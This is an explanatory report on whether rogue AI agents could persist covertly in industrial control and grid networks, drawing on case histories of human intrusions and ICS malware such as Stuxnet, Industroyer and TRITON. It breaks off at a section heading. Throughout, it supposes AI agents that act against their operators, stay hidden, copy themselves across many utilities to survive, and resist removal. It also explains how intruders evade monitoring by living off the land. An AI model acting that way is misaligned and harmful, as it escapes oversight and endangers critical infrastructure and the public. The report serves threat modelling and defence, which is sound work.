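# Could autonomous AI agents persist inside industrial control and grid networks?

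## What is a control network, and what would it mean for an AI agent to persist in one?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and turbines. Power grids, water works, refineries and railways depend on it. Information technology (IT) means the computers and networks used for the same organisation's office work, such as email, bills and documents. The controllers, servers and operator screens that together run one physical process make up an industrial control system (ICS), and the network that connects them is a control network.

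An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer with little human guidance. Agents can already explore unfamiliar computer systems and adjust their next step to what they find. An agent that began to act against the wishes of the people responsible for it would be hard to deal with in a control network, because much of the equipment is old, its owners are reluctant to switch anything off, and mistakes there have physical effects. Whether an agent could stay hidden in such a network for months or years depends on how the network works and what the agent needs to keep running.

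### One reading and one command

At a remote site in a water works, pumps might fill a storage tank while a sensor measures the water level. The sensor sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a repeating cycle. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on real controllers, breaks the cycle into three steps. The PLC reads its inputs, runs its control logic using its stored settings, and sends commands to the actuators, which are the motors, valves and switches that act on the water. If the level has dropped below the set point (the target staff have chosen), the PLC starts a pump. As the tank fills, the sensor measures the new level, and the PLC uses that reading in the next cycle.

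This control loop runs on site, without anyone at headquarters taking part. Each cycle of an OT loop takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency. No human could keep up with the fastest loops.

Monitoring from headquarters is slower. A server there runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that gathers data from many remote sites and sends them commands. It reads each PLC's values at fixed intervals, 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The tank level then appears on the operator's screen, and a database called the historian stores it. The engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program and configure the controllers, is on the same local network.

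Office staff want the figure too, for instance a planner who compares pumping hours with the electricity bill. Under *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with seven partner agencies in January 2026, the planner should never connect to the control network. Instead, the historian sends a copy of its data, in one direction only, to a second historian in a buffer zone, or DMZ (demilitarised zone), and office computers query the copy.

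Commands travel the other way, from the operator to the equipment. If the operator wants a fuller tank before a hot weekend, she raises the set point on her screen, the SCADA server sends the new value to the PLC, and the PLC applies it from its next cycle on. She learns that it worked from the readings that come back along the same path. Anyone who controls a machine on that path may therefore be able to change what the equipment does and mislead her about it. The sensors and actuators offer her little protection, since many of them, as NIST notes, cannot prove that a message came from them.

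In a substation, a protective relay monitors a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. A server that polls devices every few seconds would be far too slow to do this, so the relay's own programming lets it act without instructions from the control centre. The relay reports to the SCADA server directly or through a remote terminal unit, a field computer that collects readings from several devices.

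Reaching one of these controllers is not enough to control the process. An intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, also has to learn how each site is set up. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same pump command can be a named symbol on one PLC and a numbered register on another. A controller's own logic may also overwrite a value that an intruder has written.

### The layers, and the gaps in them

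Engineers usually draw this arrangement as the Purdue model, a stack of levels ordered by distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, still treat the model as widely accepted in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

| Level | What sits there | In the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor |
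| 1 | Local controllers | PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA server, operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian |
| Buffer zone | Services that both sides may reach | Copy of the historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The planner's computer |

NIST recommends firewalls that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer on Level 4 can't connect directly to anything on Level 2 or below. Engineers call this segmentation. An intruder who starts from an employee's mailbox must then cross several boundaries to reach a pump. NIST also observes that operators differ considerably in how strictly they control traffic leaving the control network, and some restrict it much less than incoming traffic. This weakness matters for persistence because an intruder who wants to stay usually wants to send data out.

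Real sites depart from the drawing, often for sensible reasons. Field sites are far away, so many have a separate modem or network connection that lets staff diagnose and repair equipment remotely. Suppliers maintain the machines they sold and want their own connections. NCSC prefers one well-guarded access point in the buffer zone to a separate entrance for each supplier. It also warns of undocumented devices inside delivered products, and of radio links that are part of the network's edge but missing from diagrams. Business systems and cloud services draw more and more data from the plant. Engineers used to keep safety systems, which bring a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, physically separate from the ordinary control system, but the two now sometimes exchange data.

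The crudest departure is a controller that anyone on the internet can reach. On 30 July 2026, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on PLCs at American water utilities of all sizes. Intruders had changed passwords and locked operators out, and the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published the same day, reports incidents in at least seven states within a few days, some with loss of pressure or flooding. CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The most common case was a PLC attached directly to a cellular modem, and Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) adds that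 many had no firewall or gateway in between.

At such a site, Level 1 of the Purdue model connects to the internet without passing through the firewalls at higher levels, so they do not protect the pump. The utility may not know about the connection. CISA warned that operators, vendors or integrators had installed some of these modems without documenting them, so even utilities with mature security should check for them. The FBI and EPA found similar set-ups from outside suppliers at several of the victims, so one supplier's practices can expose many customers.

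Estimates of how many such devices exist come from scanning the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 internet-exposed hosts running industrial control services worldwide, roughly 4% more than in 2024, with over 40,000 of them in the United States. Censys sells internet-scanning products and so has a commercial interest in the problem, though CISA's warnings are consistent with its findings. About 70% of the hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration data often identify only the telephone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller in a pump house may not know whom to warn. The count covers all exposed hosts, some of which may be unimportant.

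The intruders in the July attacks also gave up on staying hidden when they locked operators out. These cases are good evidence that the insecurely connected edge of a utility's network can be easy to enter, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an intruder could remain there.

### What an agent consists of

In a public request for information, NIST (2026) described an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives it tools. This definition is useful here because it separates the model from the scaffolding, and the two can be on different machines.

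The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer must hold in memory to run it. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. A second program, the runner, makes it an agent by carrying out the actions it requests. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a pump keeps stopping. The model writes a request to open yesterday's alarm log, and the runner checks the request, opens the log and passes the contents back. The model then requests the maintenance record, and the process continues until it produces an answer or reaches its step limit. The agent's tools are whatever the runner can operate for the model, such as a command line, a database query or a connection to a controller. Credentials, such as passwords, keys and accounts, determine what those tools can reach, so a model with an engineer's login is a far more serious concern than the same model with permission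 only to read the historian.

An agent also depends on the record of its earlier steps. Its weights normally stay the same while it works, so whatever it has learned about a particular site exists only in that record. Long sessions with a controller can produce a record larger than a model can process at once, so Zhou and colleagues built their test framework to condense older steps. An agent that lost its record in a restart could still be running afterwards, but it would have to learn the site again from scratch.

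A rogue agent is one that pursues goals against the intent of its developer or operator and acts outside their control. "Operator" here means whoever deployed the agent, which may or may not be the utility. An agent can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything, as long as its actions keep steering towards a result that its developer or operator would have forbidden. It doesn't matter how the agent came to have that goal. An agent that breaks a pump by mistake is therefore not rogue, and neither is one that attacks a water works on a criminal's orders, since it does what its operator wants. An attack ordered by a criminal and one by a rogue agent might look identical from inside the water works, so tests in which researchers tell an agent to attack a controller are still relevant to rogue agents. These tests measure what an agent can do, but not whether it would do it unasked.

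### Resident, remote and installed agents

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, with a version for industrial systems. MITRE defines persistence in that version as maintaining access to systems and devices across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. That definition is enough for human intruders, because they are safely elsewhere. For an AI agent to persist, both its access and the agent itself have to last, and they may be in different places.

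A resident agent runs its model on machines inside the control network. It needs no outside connection, so cutting every external link does not stop it. It does need a computer that can hold the model's weights. That rules out most of the equipment described above, since NIST notes that many control devices lack the memory and computing power even for added security software. The question for a defender is therefore whether any of the utility's own machines could run a capable model, and whether anyone would notice if one did.

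A remote agent's model runs outside the control network, on rented or stolen computers or in a developer's data centre. The agent keeps only its access inside the network, which could be a stolen account or a forgotten modem. Human intruders are in the same position, including the members of Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state. The defender has to find out which connections leave the network and who is at the other end. Cutting the right connection stops the agent from acting on the plant. Any software it had left behind would then be ordinary malware, which can only follow its programming. But the agent itself would be beyond the utility's reach and could try again.

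An installed agent is one that the utility or a supplier deployed on purpose. It has an account, a budget and probably a support contract. It doesn't need to break in, and a search for intruders will not find it because its traffic is legitimate. The defender has to determine whether the agent does only what it was installed to do, which is harder than determining whether a program belongs on the network at all. The model may run on a server in the plant or in a supplier's cloud. For now, distance from the machinery limits the problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models, which estimate for example when a bearing will fail, on Levels 0 to 3, and language models typically in the business layers above, where they may work on data exported from the plant. But in May, CISA (2026) described agentic AI as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments.

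### Five conditions

To persist covertly in a control network, an agent has to get in, have somewhere to run or a link to the outside, survive restarts and maintenance, and remain unnoticed. If somebody notices it, it also has to survive the response.

The three forms differ most in how they meet the entry condition. An installed agent meets it by definition. A remote agent can get in the way people do, through a supplier's connection or an exposed device, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that some of these routes are open. Entry is hardest for a resident agent, because it has to bring its model weights into the network as well as gain access.

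An agent can meet the next condition either by running locally, which requires hardware that control networks rarely have, or by running elsewhere, which requires a link that the network's owner can find and cut.

An intruder in an OT network has fewer interruptions to survive than one in an office network. An office computer lasts three to five years and restarts whenever an update requires it. NIST gives 10 to 15 years for typical OT equipment, and some systems exceed 20. Many industrial processes run continuously, so staff plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the owner test each update thoroughly before anyone installs it. NCSC notes that some operators decide never to update a device, which leaves it with known weaknesses. But OT maintenance is also more deliberate, and an engineer who compares a controller's program line by line with the approved version may notice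 something an automatic update would miss.

The time between an intruder's entry and its discovery is called dwell time. Control traffic is repetitive, because the same servers read the same values from the same controllers all day. NIST considers this regularity an advantage for monitoring, since anything new should stand out. But someone has to be monitoring the traffic to notice, and many older systems don't log errors, let alone intrusions. One victim of the July attacks discovered changes to its controllers' programs when staff noticed discrepancies between several sites, a comparison that a utility with a single site could not have made.

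The last condition matters even though covert persistence, strictly speaking, ends with discovery. An agent that the utility can't remove has still persisted, and one that it removes only in part may be hidden again the next day. OT also limits how defenders can respond. Shutting down a suspect server is routine in an office, but in a grid, according to NIST, even losing the microwave network that carries SCADA traffic could take a large generating unit offline and set off a cascade of failures. Much depends on whether staff can run the plant by hand. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how severely the July attacks affected each utility, and a utility with that ability is also freer to disconnect a machine it no longer trusts.

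An agent has to meet all of these conditions, so a defender only needs to block one. The conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities. For example, an agent running remotely over an outside link doesn't need to find hardware inside the network, but the people monitoring the network could detect the link. An inactive agent is the hardest to notice, but it does no harm while it stays inactive.

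## How long have human intruders stayed hidden in utilities?

Intruders have stayed hidden in the networks of power and water companies for eleven days to at least five years. The five-year stays were in office networks, and the eleven-day stay was in the control network of a heating plant. When intruders give themselves away by attacking, the length of their stay mostly reflects how long they wanted to prepare. Stays that end because somebody else finds the intruders are better evidence of how long they could hide.

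### Stays that ended with an attack

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. Operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers. These figures come from Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources funded by the US Department of Energy.

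The laboratory says the intruders likely got in as early as May 2014, 575 days before the blackout, when one of the companies received an email with a malicious attachment. That date is uncertain because the email belonged to a campaign against Ukraine's railway administration, and another phishing attack hit a distributor in western Ukraine at the end of March 2015. If the intruders got in through the later attack, they were inside for about nine months before the blackout. Both counts start with an email, and the intruders reached the operators' screens later, using stolen passwords.

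Staff had chances to catch the intruders. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 traces that the intruders could have left before the attack and rates 34 of them as highly perceivable. In May 2014, 16 of 52 antivirus products recognised the malicious file, but it still infected a computer. However, the laboratory compiled its list knowing the outcome of the attack, and most of these clues would have been much less obvious at the time.

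The intruders had also prepared to hinder the response. They disabled the converters that let the control centres operate the breakers remotely, flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. The companies restored power within six hours because they could send engineers to work the substations by hand, using switchgear that worked without the computers. More than two months later, staff were still running the substations manually.

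Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, cut power in Ukraine again in October 2022. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, reconstructed the operation for Mandiant, a firm that sells incident response. Sandworm had entered the victim's network by June 2022, and investigators never found out how. It set its remote access to restart whenever a machine rebooted. For up to three months, it may also have had access to the SCADA system that controlled the substations.

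On 10 October the group probably used that system to open circuit breakers, and the power failed. A file date suggests that the attack could have been ready about three weeks earlier. The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities, including the victim's, so Proska and colleagues think Sandworm may have held the attack back until the right moment.

On 29 December 2025, intruders tried to destroy equipment and data at 30 or more wind and solar sites in Poland and at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They may have had access to the plant for seven to ten months. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, dates the first suspicious activity there to between March and May. In July an intruder copied the database of the organisation's user accounts, and then the activity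 stopped until late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both periods, so there may instead have been two intruders who each stayed for a shorter time.

Security software on the plant's computers detected a likely attempt to steal passwords months before the attack, but the alert did not keep intruders out permanently. On 29 December the same software stopped a data-wiping program on more than 100 machines after the antivirus software had missed it.

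The earliest trace of the intruders that CERT Polska describes at the wind and solar sites is from 8 December. They may have arrived sooner, but they reset the firewalls on the last day, which destroyed most of the evidence. The sites lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity.

Intruders also attacked a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, on the same morning, but the public did not hear of it for months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, traces the intruders back to a wind farm whose only link to the plant was that both had equipment on a private mobile data network run by the grid operator. One controller at the plant still had its factory password. Between 18 and 25 December the intruders explored the control network, and on the 29th they stopped several PLCs, which shut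 down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment.

Maintenance was under way at the time, so the staff blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the failure for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and suspected a connection, but needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Customers never lost their heating, but while getting the plant running again the operators had reset the PLCs, which erased the logs stored on them. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the intruders' route only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a reset. It also says the wider attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant.

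### Stays that ended with a discovery

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, has mostly waited inside the networks it has entered. American agencies and their foreign partners issued joint advisory AA24-038A about the group on 7 February 2024 (NSA, 2024). The advisory, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, contains the longest dwell time in this field. The agencies had seen indications that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. They believe with high confidence that it wants to be able to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or a war. China denies any involvement.

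The five-year figure calls for some caution because the agencies write of "access and footholds", which need not mean continuous activity, and they neither name the victims nor publish the underlying evidence. They describe shorter periods of activity in more detail. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving between servers and reached a machine next to the control equipment. Connections saved on that machine may have given them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another organisation, they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

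The group did very little else once it had working accounts. It returned to the same organisations over several years to steal current passwords. At one victim, it probably copied the account database from three different servers over four years. An intruder who does this can keep access despite routine password changes, because a new password locks them out only until the next theft.

The best-documented victim is a very small utility, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two towns in Massachusetts, has no power plants and is not part of the bulk electric system. On Friday 17 November 2023, its general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call from someone who said he was from the FBI. The caller told him the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler thought it was a scam, according to the account he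 gave the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities. He called the FBI's local office himself and still had doubts until federal agents came to his office on Monday.

The intruders had been there since February. They had found a weakness in a firewall that an outside security provider had not finished updating. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* adds that they installed no malware and used stolen logins to pass as an employee. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders sought operating procedures and data on the layout of the energy grid, according to Dragos, a firm that sells monitoring for industrial networks and worked on the case.

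Later accounts disagree about where in the network the intruders were. Miller (2025), in *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller*, told a US government commission that they had infiltrated the utility's OT systems, and TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* also puts them in the OT network. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* refers to the IT environment instead. Dragos's 2025 case study explains why accounts could differ. It places the intruders' movements "close to the utility's OT" and lists office and control traffic on the same network among the utility's earlier problems. Lawler likewise recalls a flat network in which an administrator's login gave access to everything. The intruders were therefore on a shared network within reach of the control equipment, with no real boundary in between. Neither Lawler nor Dragos describes them operating any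 of that equipment, and CBS News reports that they had not gained operational control.

Sources also disagree about who found the intruders. TechRadar credits Dragos, and ITPro says the discovery came while the utility was installing Dragos's security products. Miller credits the FBI, and he is right. In the Dragos case study, the utility sped up the installation after the intrusion was discovered, and Dragos's analysts identified the movements near the control equipment only after that. The case study does not identify who made the discovery, and Dragos, which wrote it to promote the monitoring it sells, would hardly have left out a discovery of its own. According to Lawler, some sensors had already been in place for a month or two when the FBI called, and they then helped to establish where the intruders had been and when. His account also rules out the version in The Record's *Volt Typhoon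 hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*, in which the utility turned to Dragos only after the breach came to light.

The well-known figure of "more than 300 days" is slightly too high for how long the intruders stayed hidden. There are 289 days from 1 February to 17 November 2023, and 262 from the end of February. The total passes 300 only by including about another month in which federal investigators, with Lawler's permission, left the intruders alone to watch them. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch with help from CISA.

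### Why living off the land lengthens a stay

Volt Typhoon is the standard example of living off the land, which means using a system's own tools and valid accounts instead of malware. Much security software looks for things that don't belong on a computer, especially files known to be malicious, so it has little to find when an intruder brings none. The intruder leaves only logins and administrative actions, each of which an employee might have carried out for a good reason.

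To recognise such an intruder, a defender has to know what is normal for each account and machine, and CISA and its partners found that many organisations have never established this baseline. Living off the land also makes it harder for victims to help each other. When a utility finds new malware, it can share the malware's fingerprint, and hundreds of others can search for it the same day. Volt Typhoon generally leaves no such fingerprints, so each victim has to start its search almost from nothing. Evidence also disappears because computers overwrite old logs and the group selectively deleted others. The agencies therefore tell defenders to assume that the intruders have been there for a long time, and to look first at the kinds of record that survive longest.

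Sandworm applied the same idea to the control system itself, opening the breakers with a component of the victim's own SCADA software. Earlier attackers had used custom malware such as Industroyer. Proska and colleagues argue that using the existing software probably saved the group time and resources. It also means defenders have to look for misuse of software they already run, as well as for new files.

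The large Polish plant offers a rough comparison between using what is already on a network and bringing in new software. For months the intruder moved around mainly through remote-desktop connections that the staff also used, and kept its access. The security software caught the wiping program on the day it arrived. But programs that destroy files are inherently conspicuous, and by then the intruder no longer needed to hide, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

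Living off the land, which means using tools already on the system, disguises intruders better than it disguises their actions. Copying an entire account database is unusual whichever tool does it, and so is a file server suddenly contacting a pump controller. These actions should stand out most in the repetitive traffic of a control network, if anyone is monitoring it.

### The dwell times compared

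| Case | Entry | Discovery | Length of stay | How far in | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors | May 2014 at the earliest | 23 December 2015 | Up to 575 days | Operators' screens, breakers | Operators, during the attack |
| Sandworm in Ukraine | June 2022 or earlier | 10 October 2022 | About 4 months or more, up to 3 of them with SCADA access | SCADA system | Nobody before the outage, as far as is known |
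| Volt Typhoon, longest cases | Not published | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | Office networks | US agencies |
| Volt Typhoon, water utility | Not published | By February 2024 | At least 9 months | Server next to control equipment | US agencies |
| Littleton | February 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 262 to 289 days | Shared network, close to control equipment | FBI |
| Large Polish heat plant | March to May 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 7 to 10 months, if it was one intruder | Internal network, including machines with "scada" in their names | Security software, during the attack |
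| Polish wind and solar sites | 8 December 2025 or earlier | 29 December 2025 | 3 weeks or more | Substation controllers | Grid operators lost contact |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 11 days | SCADA system, PLCs | Staff saw the failure, CERT Polska recognised an attack |

Intruders have stayed longest in the systems furthest from the machinery. The longest stay on a control system itself with a published estimate is Sandworm's, and the group may have had access for up to three months. This doesn't show that control networks are hard to hide in, because Sandworm and the intruders in Poland left when they had done what they came for, and nobody knows how much longer they could have stayed.

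None of the utilities identified here is known to have found and removed its intruder without outside help before any attack. They learned of the intrusion from a federal agency or from the attack itself. The large Polish plant came closest to catching its intruder alone, with an alert in the summer.

A simple model helps to show how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that in each month an intruder faces the same chance *p* of discovery, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance of getting through one month is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of remaining undiscovered after *n* months is

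(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance that an intruder remains after a year is 0.95^12, or 54%. If *p* is 20%, it is 0.80^12, or 7%. Both values are illustrative, and the cases in the table are too few and too varied to estimate *p* from.

The model helps explain the five-year stays. If the chance of detection is 5% a month, an intruder has only about a 4.6% chance of lasting 60 months. But Volt Typhoon had many victims. If it entered 200 networks, the number the FBI gave Lawler, about nine of the intrusions would still be undetected after five years. At 20% a month, almost certainly none would be. We would therefore expect a large campaign against moderately weak defences to produce a few very long stays, even if the typical victim could detect intruders.

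In reality *p* varies over time and between utilities. It rises when the intruder does something new or the defender installs sensors, and it can jump when an outside agency takes an interest. Suppose half of a group of utilities have a *p* of 5% and half have a *p* of 20%, with one intruder in each. After a year about 30% of the intruders remain, and almost nine in ten of those are at the utilities with weaker monitoring. The long stays that are eventually discovered will mostly be at these utilities, so they are a poor guide to how long an intruder would last at a well-monitored one.

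### What is missing from the record

The table includes only intrusions that were discovered, so it omits intruders who are still hidden and those who left without a trace. This biases the known dwell times downwards, because the intruders who are best at hiding are the least likely to appear. American officials said that any count of Volt Typhoon's victims was "likely an underestimate", according to The Record. An opening statement at a U.S. House hearing attributed the uncertainty partly to the intrusions being designed to escape detection.

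An intrusion can easily go unrecorded even after it stops a turbine. The case at the smaller Polish plant would probably have been recorded as a maintenance fault if the staff had kept the supposed contractor's error to themselves, or if it had happened in a quieter week. Other utilities know about an intrusion and don't disclose it. CBS News found that Littleton was the only utility willing to talk about being hacked by China.

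The published cases are also biased in the opposite direction. A utility that notices a strange login on the second day and blocks the account has little reason to publish a report, so short, failed intrusions are missing too. Their absence can make utilities look worse at catching intruders than they are. It is impossible to tell from the public record which bias is larger. For the longest stays the first one matters more, so five years is best read as a minimum for how long an intruder can stay hidden, not as a typical stay.

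Most of the long stays took place in office networks or at their edge. Hundreds of users do unpredictable things on an office network all day, which helps an intruder pass as an employee. It would be a mistake to apply the five-year figure to a network of PLCs and relays. There is little evidence of long, hidden stays at that level, and there would be little even if such stays were common, because many of these devices keep few records that could reveal them.

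### What carries over to AI agents

The weaknesses that let these intruders stay would be just as useful to an AI agent. A factory password works for anyone who enters it, and a monitoring system that records a login from a valid account doesn't show whether a person or a program made it. The advisory on Volt Typhoon also cites industry observers who saw the intruders try commands, adjust them and repeat them, as an agent does in an unfamiliar system.

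The comparison fits a remote agent best because, like Volt Typhoon, it would keep only its access inside the network. An installed agent also resembles the group in that it has a valid account from the start. The record offers almost no support in the case of a resident agent. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an intruder kept anything as large and demanding as a capable AI model running on a victim's machines, which would be close to the opposite of living off the land.

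These intruders also had help that a rogue agent could not count on. They worked in teams, although Proska and colleagues suspect that poor coordination between people or sub-teams explains why Sandworm's data-wiping program hit the office network but spared the SCADA system, where it would have helped cover the group's tracks. They had the backing of states, which could fund years of access with no immediate return and time an attack to a missile strike. They also had networks of hijacked devices. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA and its partners were still warning of Volt Typhoon and similar groups, which route their connections through compromised home and office devices. One such network had infected more than 200,000 devices.

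State backing matters most after a discovery. When the FBI exposed the intrusion in Littleton, Volt Typhoon lost access to one small utility, but its members could continue elsewhere. A rogue agent has no government to shelter it, and its own developer or operator would have strong reason to look for it. If they find and shut down the computers running its model, and no other copies exist, it loses all its footholds at once. Any account it still held at a water utility would then be a risk only if someone else found the password.

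An agent might make up for some of this by breaking into many utilities at once, because a program is easier to copy than a trained team. In the model above, an intruder who faces a 20% monthly chance of discovery has only a 7% chance of lasting a year at one utility. With separate footholds in ten such utilities, the chance that at least one lasts the year is about 51%. This assumes that the ten discoveries are independent, which is doubtful because copies of the same agent would probably behave alike, and the first utility to catch one could tell the others what to look for. CERT Polska recognised that the attack on the Polish substations was partly automated because it went through the devices in order of their network addresses and stopped when it failed at one.

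## What has malware written for industrial controllers managed to do?

Stuxnet is the only malware publicly known to have damaged industrial equipment by itself in a network with no internet connection. It struck an Iranian enrichment plant in the late 2000s, after long preparation by people who knew the plant in detail. Later programs spied, cut off power or heating for hours or days, failed, or needed a person to run them.

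Malware is the closest precedent for a resident agent, whose model would run inside the control network without outside help. Human intruders such as Volt Typhoon could change their plans based on what they found, but a program cut off from its makers has only the instructions they gave it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the controllers of the gas centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. No government has admitted to writing it, though journalists and former officials attribute it to the United States and Israel.

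Stuxnet had to reach the centrifuge plant's isolated control network on USB sticks or infected laptops. It spread between Windows computers until it reached one that engineers used to program the plant's Siemens controllers, and from there it altered the controllers' logic. Before doing any harm, it compared the equipment attached to each controller with a built-in description of its target, and it stayed inactive unless the two matched. When they matched, it waited, changed the speed of the centrifuges for less than an hour, and then let them run normally for weeks. Meanwhile, the operators saw readings that Stuxnet had recorded earlier, when nothing was wrong.

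All this required what engineers call process comprehension, a nearly complete understanding of an industrial system. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats Stuxnet as the leading example of an attack that relied on this understanding. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on many of the machines used in enrichment before releasing it, which must have been slow and expensive.

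Stuxnet's makers needed this knowledge in advance because they could not count on controlling the malware once it was inside Natanz. An intruder with a live connection can try a command, watch the result and correct a mistake. Infected computers with internet access could fetch updates for Stuxnet, but the sabotage had to work without updates. The makers therefore had to decide beforehand which controllers to attack, what speeds would damage a centrifuge, and what the operators would expect to see on their screens.

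The centrifuges at Natanz failed without apparent cause. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 1,000 of some 9,000 broke. The security firm Symantec later found a version of Stuxnet that was already circulating in November 2007, but nobody identified the malware until June 2010, when a small Belarusian antivirus company examined an Iranian customer's computers that kept restarting. Stuxnet therefore went unrecognised for at least two and a half years, though how much of that time it spent inside Natanz is not public. It was discovered because it spread. It reached about 100,000 computers, but it left the machinery at other sites alone because none of them matched the setup it was written to attack.

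Stuxnet shows that code can enter an isolated network, survive there and do damage without further instructions. The program was about half a megabyte, and its makers had made the main decisions in advance. An AI agent could in principle work out on site much of what they had to know beforehand, but to do that while running inside the network, it would need a model at least ten thousand times larger than Stuxnet.

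### Havex and the two versions of Industroyer

Havex, which security firms described in 2014, only collected information. The US Justice Department later charged officers of Russia's Federal Security Service over the campaign, which infected more than 17,000 devices, partly through tampered software on industrial suppliers' websites. One component listed the control servers it could find, and people elsewhere decided what to do with the results. Making such a list was risky. According to Cary and Cebul, one copy was reportedly discovered after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant. An AI agent with no knowledge of a site would have to explore it in much the same way.

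Industroyer, also called CRASHOVERRIDE, was the first code known to cause a blackout. Sandworm used it against a transmission substation near Kyiv on 17 December 2016, and part of the city lost power. Most accounts say the blackout lasted a little over one hour, though Cary and Cebul say in one passage that it lasted several hours.

Industroyer was designed to work even if its makers didn't know every detail of the target network. Two of its modules used information from Sandworm's 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity distributors, while another two guessed device names until they found real ones. Cary and Cebul consider this automated search a significant step because the malware could find targets without its makers fully understanding the industrial process. A timer started the attack, so nobody had to move a cursor across an operator's screen as in 2015. Industroyer also tried to disrupt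 the grid's protection equipment, but that part of the attack failed.

Sandworm returned with Industroyer2 in April 2022. This version also had a timer, but it carried a fixed list of equipment at particular substations, so the group would have had to rebuild it for each new victim. In that respect it was closer to Stuxnet than to the first Industroyer. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security software firm ESET found it around the time it was due to run, and Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack. The intruders had been in the targeted company's network since February at the latest, but the malware dated from 23 March, about two weeks before defenders found it.

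Both versions could carry out the final step without an operator, but people had first broken into the network and installed them. Once that preparation is complete, such an attack needs little independence, because a timer can start it.

### TRITON and the safety controllers

The TRITON attack was more ambitious than Industroyer, but it failed. It targeted the safety system at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. An intruder who controls such a system can prevent it from stopping a dangerous process, or use it to stop a safe one. The intruders worked remotely through an engineering workstation that could program the safety controllers, and used TRITON to try to gain lasting access to the controllers.

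Cary and Cebul recount that in 2017 an error in malware put a plant's safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down. Without the error, the intruders could have gone on to cause physical damage. Each safety controller had three processors that checked one another's work, and when a check failed, the system stopped the process as designed. The shutdown didn't depend on a security product raising an alarm.

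The plant shut down twice, in June and in August. Staff blamed the first shutdown on an equipment fault, and only the second led to the investigation that uncovered TRITON. The intruders may have been in the company's office network since 2014. The effects of a mistake in a control system can therefore be obvious and still go unexplained for months, as also happened at the smaller Polish heat plant.

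About 18,000 other sites used the same safety device, but Cary and Cebul note that the malware would not have worked elsewhere without modification.

### PIPEDREAM, FrostyGoop and IOCONTROL

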